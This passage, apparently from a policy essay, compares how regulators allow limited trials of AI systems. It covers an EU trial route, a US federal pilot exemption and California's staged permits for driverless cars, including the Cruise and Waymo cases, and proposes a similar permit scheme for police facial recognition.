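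A year is long enough for the trial described earlier, which needs between 25 and 38 randomly chosen dates. The time limit also keeps a trial from quietly becoming permanent. But treating an authority's silence as approval is a weak check, especially if the authority has few staff who can judge a statistical plan. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules and extending the Article 60 route to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

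Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment and continue monitoring the system. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Pilots are exempt from these minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Agencies should still follow the practices where they can and, where possible, tell people about the pilot and let them choose whether to take part.

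The exemption lets an agency learn from a small test before completing all the paperwork, but it relaxes the prior testing requirement when the agency knows least about the system. The memorandum sets no limit on a pilot's duration or the number of people involved, and the official who certifies the pilot works for the agency that wants to run it.

### Driverless cars in California

California gives the decision to a separate regulator. A company that wants to run driverless cars needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy the cars commercially. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses passenger services. Each permit for driverless cars covers particular types of road, speeds, weather and other conditions.

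The California Department of Motor Vehicles can move a self-driving car company back to an earlier stage of testing. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but still let it test with safety drivers. The department said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own failures can be slow to learn of them.

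The state can also withdraw part of a permission, which lets it respond to a problem without shutting down the whole service. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company said nobody was hurt, and its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week later.

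A permit for police facial recognition could work in the same way. It might cover one software version, a maximum watchlist size and a minimum match threshold, and the regulator could suspend use in railway stations while allowing it on high streets. But a missed match is harder to notice than a car entering a closed road, because the wanted person just walks on. The permit would therefore have to require regular tests with seeded participants, or the regulator would never learn that the system had stopped finding people.
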